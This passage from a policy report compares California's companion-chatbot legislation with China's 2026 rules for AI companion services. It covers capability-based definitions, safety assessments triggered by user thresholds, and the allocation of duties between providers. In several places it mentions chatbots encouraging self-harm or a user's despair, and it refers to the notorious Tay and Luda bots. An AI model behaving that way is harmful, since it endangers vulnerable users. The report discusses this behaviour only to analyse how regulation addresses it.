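Newsom had vetoed a different approach the year before. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have banned companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. That standard is simple to state, but it depends mainly on what a bot might do, so a bot that produced such a reply once in ten million conversations might still count as capable of it. The law that passed still relies partly on capability, since its definition covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship.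 Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots for that reason.

China's rules, in force since July 2026, apply to services for the public in mainland China. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules (2026) defines these services as ones that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers who don't comply are liable. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the rules require safety measures for deploying, operating, upgrading and closing a service.

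Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They submit the reports to the provincial internet regulator. Retesting as the audience grows makes sense because more users will find more weaknesses. Luda, which talked to 820,000 people in 20 days, would probably have passed the monthly threshold in its first week.

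The number of users is a poor measure of visibility. Tay had only about 50,000 followers the day after its launch, but it was already notorious around the world. The two thresholds alone would not have prompted a second assessment in time.

Chinese scholars have criticised the rules on other grounds. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want the rules to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, and to consider users' mental condition when identifying who needs special protection. The first proposal matters when one company supplies the technology and another offers the service. If a companion app encourages a user's despair, the cause may be the app's instructions, the underlying model, or both, and an investigator would have to test the app and the model separately to find out.
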